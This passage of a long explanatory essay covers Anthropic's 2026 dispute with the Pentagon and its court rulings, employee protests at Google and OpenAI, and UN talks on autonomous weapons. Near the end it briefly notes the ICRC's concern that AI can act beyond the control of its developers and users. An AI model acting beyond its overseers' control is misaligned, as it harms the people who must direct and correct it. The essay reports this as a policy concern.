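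Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies not to let the government use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. The Pentagon had switched suppliers after the 2018 protests, and a common refusal would have made that harder to do again. But OpenAI had made its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February.

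On 9 March, Anthropic sued the government in two courts. Within hours, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, submitted a brief supporting the company. They argued that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness. This was easier to agree with than opposition to military work, since even people who approved of the Pentagon's plans could object to the punishment. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

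The protests worried some Pentagon officials, but the Pentagon still signed a contract with Google. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, quotes a New York Times report from 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company. They remembered that it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after a protest, and the employees' brief added to their concern that it might do so again.

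### Turner's attempt to stop Google

Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned but could not easily replace a few stars. He thought Dean, who jointly led Gemini and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, might be enough on his own. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon. It would have ruled out targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and all AI staff would have learned from a yearly report if management had overruled it.

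The two had lunch on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. In April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says he never got their verdict. Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

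More than 600 Google employees then asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. Google signed a classified agreement on 27 April, hours after the employees made their demand public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner writes that the agreement's language on weapons and surveillance is weaker than OpenAI's because it uses "should not" and does not bind the Pentagon. Google has not published the contract, so this account of its terms relies on press reports.

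On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, was still excluded because an appeals court had declined in April to suspend one of the Pentagon's designations of the company. With more suppliers, the Pentagon has less to fear from a refusal by any one of them.

Turner left Google on 9 June and published his account in July. In a shorter version, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding limits. That is plausible, but Google might have signed even if Dean had threatened to leave. Dean did leave in August to found a company with three colleagues, though Turner acknowledges that no public information connects this with the Pentagon. So nobody knows whether one prominent researcher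 could have stopped the deal.

Turner also criticises well-known researchers outside Google. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, told a conference in February that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket". According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a public statement from the association that had organised the conference, and its director promised a poll of members, but neither happened. This is Turner's account of people who disappointed him, and they may have had reasons he didn't know about. If he is right, some researchers who had publicly opposed a type of weapon were much less willing to oppose a particular government.

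Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees said publicly that they had resigned over the April deal. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) lists a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among the laboratory's troubles, along with delayed models and the loss of senior staff. There is no sign that Google changed the contract because of these departures.

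Google stopped bidding for one military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner takes this as evidence that the company can still turn down work that is obviously about weapons. A general-purpose model is harder to judge, because the same product can be used to summarise reports or select targets, and the customer doesn't have to tell the company how it uses the model. Someone who has pledged not to work on autonomous weapons can therefore help improve such a model without learning whether they have broken the pledge.

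### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In California, a federal judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

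In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, saying it would not manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without any bad motive, because the law concerns a supplier's actions rather than its reasons. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing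 that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a company that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking the same label.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The judges disagree more directly about the government's motive. The California judge thought the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court's majority thought it had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. If the majority is right, an AI company may criticise military policy freely but risks a penalty if it puts its objections into a contract.

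On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

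A complete victory for Anthropic would make it less damaging for a company to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. The California judge, who ruled for the company on nearly every point, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

### Did the refusal restrain the Pentagon?

There is strong evidence that Anthropic's refusal did not constrain the Pentagon, which had a replacement within hours and agreements with eight companies nine weeks later. Several companies could supply a leading AI model in 2026, whereas the two chemical companies that stalled the Army's nerve-gas shells in 1990 had few competitors. The government also punished Anthropic heavily enough to make other companies hesitate to refuse.

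The refusal usefully drew public attention to contract terms that governments and companies usually keep private. OpenAI felt it had to publish part of its agreement and then strengthen it. Anthropic also kept some influence, since a federal judge ruled that much of the punishment was illegal and officials kept talking to the company about Mythos. But if the reports about Google's contract are right, Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI's less than two months later, even though OpenAI had asked for its terms to be available to everyone.

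Contract wording matters only if it changes what the armed forces do, and there is very little public evidence about whether it does. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its two limits had not yet hindered the military's use of Claude. If so, they had not yet restrained the military, though they might have later. In the one known dispute over an operation, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude, reportedly in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this to mean the company might switch off its software. There is no evidence that Anthropic tried to, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

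The most useful evidence would be a comparison of what the same military units did with Claude and with its replacements. If they began using the new models for tasks that Anthropic had prohibited, Anthropic's limits had been restraining them. If their work stayed the same, either those limits had made no difference or the new contracts restrained them just as well. Records from OpenAI's filters could help separate these two explanations by showing how often the filters blocked a request and whether the Pentagon then dropped it or asked OpenAI to loosen the filters. In September, The Intercept, Biddle's publication, reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no". This suggests that the Pentagon found refusals a nuisance, but it doesn't show which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

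The companies often lack this information. Turner writes that Amodei still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of the school in Minab. The missile struck the day after Hegseth's announcement, when the armed forces could still use Claude under the six-month phase-out. Congress could ask for the records, but a company that sells a model for classified work generally cannot.

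### Who should set the limits?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If Anthropic may refuse to help with surveillance, another company could refuse to help defend an ally it dislikes.

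This is a good argument against letting a company control a weapon after selling it, but a much weaker one against refusing to sell. In his statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he offered to help it switch to another one. A company with several competitors does not have a veto over those decisions. The argument also does not justify punishing a company for declining a contract, since the government can protect its authority by buying elsewhere.

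The democratic objection to refusal becomes stronger as refusal becomes more effective. If every leading company had held to the same two limits, as the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted, a few unelected executives and their staff would have decided what the American armed forces could do with the best AI. The objection would have applied even though many people would have welcomed those limits.

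Congress could set the same limits with much better authority, and it has restrained the Pentagon before, as it did with the anti-satellite missile in the 1980s. Turner came to a similar conclusion after failing to persuade Google. He writes that society "cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm", and wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Amodei's complaint about surveillance was also partly that the law is outdated. A new law would bind the Pentagon even if it changed suppliers.

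## Have governments moved toward a ban on autonomous weapons?

Governments have moved some way toward written rules on autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed to ban any. They have discussed the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 parties gave a group of experts two more years to draft an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Most states want a treaty, but the United States and Russia do not, and either can block one under the CCW's consensus rule. AI researchers helped start the talks but have had much less visible influence on what governments agreed.

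### How the subject reached the agenda

In 2009, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Governments took little notice. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argues in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which humanitarian causes receive attention. On weapons, the most important are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

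Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012 and helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That same month, a UN investigator recommended a moratorium, according to *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a timeline from the Future of Life Institute. In November 2013, the CCW's parties accepted a French proposal to discuss the weapons. This sequence fits Carpenter's theory, since researchers had already raised the alarm but governments responded only after a large human rights organisation took it up. The public argument over American drone strikes probably helped too.

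Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, joined the campaign after Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013. He writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that he then gave dozens of presentations, led a delegation of scientists to the White House and spoke to diplomats at the CCW's 2015 meeting in Geneva. Campaigners were saying that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most.

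Russell doubted that moral arguments alone would sway the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that armed quadcopters would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, because each could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, a shipping container might hold a million of them, and nobody would need to supervise each one. He compared this argument to the one against biological weapons that Nixon had accepted.

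Russell's argument pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not the Americans or the British, who he suspected wanted to stay ahead of any enemy in AI weapons. Unlike Nixon's advisers, Russell had to tell officials that the weapons would work very well, which could also give them a reason to want the weapons first.

In 2017, Russell helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that kill politicians and students. It premiered at that November's CCW meeting, where the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. In 2021, UN investigators reported that Turkish Kargu drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, although experts dispute whether the drones were choosing their own targets. By 2022, Russell judged that advocacy, public outreach and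 private meetings of experts had "all yielded little progress so far".

### Slow talks in Geneva

After three informal meetings, the CCW's parties decided in 2016 to set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. CNAS's *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017) reports that before the group's first session, dozens of robotics and AI researchers and executives signed an open letter urging it to make progress. In 2019, the parties adopted 11 guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but the principles did not prohibit anything.

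The American and Russian delegations resisted even modest wording. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session that ran until 3 a.m., in which both objected to calling human control a critical issue. In 2021, the group could not agree on a report.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign had chosen the wrong strategy. They compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines and concluded that it was copying methods suited to a different kind of weapon. People can photograph and count landmines, whereas autonomy is a function that armies can add to many weapons. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to demand that states be obliged to keep humans in control, and to look beyond the CCW. They also wanted more emphasis on human dignity and less on accidental deaths,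 which better software might reduce.

Diplomats later made more progress on human control than on prohibitions, which suggests that this advice was sound. Human control may also be easier to agree on because each army can interpret it for itself.

### The text of September 2026

In 2023, the parties asked the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group held 30 days of formal meetings on them over three years and adopted the result on 4 September 2026.

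The text includes the working description of lethal autonomous weapons, with an exception for attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have chosen the specific target, or group of targets, and the timing. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a "group" meant something like a particular formation the attackers had identified, not a whole class of objects. A drone that follows a tank its pilot has picked would therefore be exempt, but one sent to find and attack any tank in an area would not.

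Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account of the text's other provisions. Under the text, states should limit the types of target and the area and length of an operation, and be able to shut the weapons down where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. Responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine.

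AI research is easiest to recognise in the passages on bias, although armed forces had their own reasons to worry about operators who trust machines too much. Earlier drafts had also said that the weapons must be reliable and predictable, and that people must be able to trace what the weapons had done, but these technical safeguards disappeared. The following week, Brazil's delegate regretted the loss of all three, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Norway's delegate added that a human would no longer have to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes but did not name them.

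AI researchers have more authority than diplomats on whether a system behaves predictably, so this was a good subject for their professional societies. In 2022, Russell was trying to get the two largest societies, one for engineers and one for computer scientists, to take a position. Neither appears in UNODA's list of working papers and side events for the expert group's 2026 sessions. Egypt, Türkiye and the ICRC submitted papers, and Stop Killer Robots organised three events, including one about investors. The list wouldn't show whether researchers advised delegations or campaigners privately.

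The ICRC's delegate said the text mostly restated general principles of existing law and gave too little guidance to people who develop or use the weapons. But the ICRC thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and opposed using the group's work as a step toward a binding treaty.

### The October vote

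By early September, 76 states had said they would negotiate on the basis of the draft text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They included 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the campaign, counted 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument.

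On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

Earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons received similar support, with 164 votes in 2023 and 161 in 2024. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, which mainly asked the UN to collect states' views, but against the 2026 one, which asked for negotiations. These General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the five opponents included three of the countries furthest ahead in developing the weapons.

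### What the Review Conference decided

Journalists and officials disagreed about whether the November conference had failed. The Guardian reported that the talks had "collapsed", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The news agency AFP wrote in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that countries had agreed to open a path toward an agreement. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward", as quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

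The mandate supports parts of all three accounts. The experts must "elaborate", by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. They must also consider whether the law needs to develop further. Their report, due in 2028, will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The table, based on Nihon Jiji Shimbun's comparison of the conference papers, shows the proposals.

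| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
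| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

This goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements. But they have 20 days of formal meetings to do it, compared with the 30 they spent on the elements, and the parties have not settled their main disagreement. Any one of the 128 parties can still stop the group from recommending a binding protocol in 2028.

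Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave a harsher account in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He said that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate. Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the parties never adopted an agenda and met informally all week. Under a consensus rule, a government can stall a proposal it dislikes by using up the time on procedure.

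Researchers' influence is hard to find in the mandate but visible in the case for a stronger one. When the ICRC renewed its call for a treaty on 21 November, it cited signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users, a concern that comes largely from AI research. The ICRC did not persuade the parties to adopt the ban it wanted on unpredictable weapons.

### Where the main states stand

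The table summarises positions that governments took in September and November 2026.

| State or group | What it wanted | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | Easier to update; no proven need for new legal limits |
| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions | Existing law is enough; each state should decide how to keep control |
| China | A mandate that every party could accept | Supports developing rules within the CCW |
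| India | More structured discussion | Rules should not hinder research or stigmatise the technology |
| Israel | Continued discussion under the CCW | The September text leaves the form of any instrument open |
| Britain | A new mandate that preserves consensus | The CCW has the necessary legal, military and technical experts |
| France | Open to a negotiating mandate, but willing to compromise | Several technical and legal questions remain |
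| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol, negotiated quickly | After ten years of talks, the remaining issues belong in negotiations |

American and Russian officials both argue that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russell replies that this assumes armies will use them much as they use piloted drones. If armies attack more often because the weapons are cheap, more civilians could die even if each attack is more accurate.

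China's position is less favourable to a ban than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and one feature of an unacceptable weapon was that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies want a weapon they can't switch off, so a ban limited to such weapons would require them to give up very little.

European states are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed writing a protocol within a year, while Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without specifying its legal form. Some Asian governments worry more about which countries would join. Singapore's delegate called a binding treaty the "gold standard" for many states, but said that one without the countries that build the weapons would hardly be effective.

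### Promises that governments control

Some governments have adopted their own rules. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban, so the directive was almost certainly not a response. Paul Scharre, who later co-wrote the CNAS study of arms control, had led the group that drafted it. He influenced policy from inside the government, as did many scientists who advised on earlier weapons.

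The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it revised in January 2023, requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in an emergency. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or any other country.

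In February 2023, the State Department proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for testing, trained operators, senior oversight and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the states that endorse it. The first version also called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November did not.

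The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, the first of which was held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both supported that summit's call to action. China did not endorse the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. These commitments were voluntary, so American and Chinese reluctance extends beyond binding treaties.

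In November 2024, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other complies, though neither has much to gain by cheating.

These measures give armed forces a shared vocabulary and may lead to more careful testing. But governments mostly promised to do what they said they were already doing, and they can withdraw the promises at any time.

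### A protocol by consensus

Supporters of a treaty could wait for the CCW to agree on a protocol. The protocol would have the approval of the United States, Russia and China, but it would bind only the states that chose to join it.

The strong resistance from the United States and Russia is surprising, since either could let others write a protocol and then decline to join. Their resistance suggests that they expect a treaty to harm their interests even if they stay out, perhaps by making the weapons look disreputable or by binding allies and suppliers. India's delegate said openly that states should avoid "stigmatization" of the technology, which governments would have less reason to worry about if they thought a taboo had no effect.

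Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties willing to negotiate would be enough to call one. But that conference would probably also work by consensus, so a single party could still block a protocol.

A more limited protocol might have a better chance. In late 2019, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed a ban on the smallest ones, defined by weight and explosive charge. It would be modeled on the 1868 ban on exploding projectiles under 400 grams. It would outlaw the swarms that Russell fears but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Inspectors could also check a drone's weight more easily than its software.

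Russell thought this would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because states would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. He also expected manufacturers to press constantly for looser limits. By 2026 the war in Ukraine posed another difficulty, because a low limit would exempt most of the drones used there, while a higher one would require both sides to give up weapons they rely on.

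### A treaty without the great powers

The alternative is for willing states to write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. Six non-governmental organisations began an international campaign against landmines in 1992. The CCW's parties tightened their rules on the mines in 1996 but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty. They signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did.

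The treaty banning anti-personnel mines still affected some countries that did not join it. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and American forces hardly used them for three decades. This is the best argument for a treaty on autonomous weapons that the great powers do not join, but the United States had other weapons and may not have needed the mines much. Russia has laid them in large numbers in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply them to Ukrainian forces. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty.

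States that feel threatened would have a similar reason to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons or leave it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun makes this argument for Japan, which the treaty would bind while North Korea, Russia and China remained free to build the weapons. Ukraine would be in a worse position, since it is already fighting an army that uses AI guidance.

Willing states could instead take a text to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Russell points out that the Assembly adopted the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 after negotiators failed to reach consensus elsewhere. But that treaty is still not in force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid this problem by requiring only a certain number of ratifications, as the landmine treaty did.

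Rauf expects the treaty's supporters to wait and see what the experts produce in 2027 and 2028 before deciding whether to leave the CCW. If they leave, they could write clear prohibitions and bring them into force without American or Russian consent. Their own armies, arms companies and exporters would have to comply. Evidence from landmines suggests that some states outside the treaty might also hold back, at least while they could fight without the weapons.
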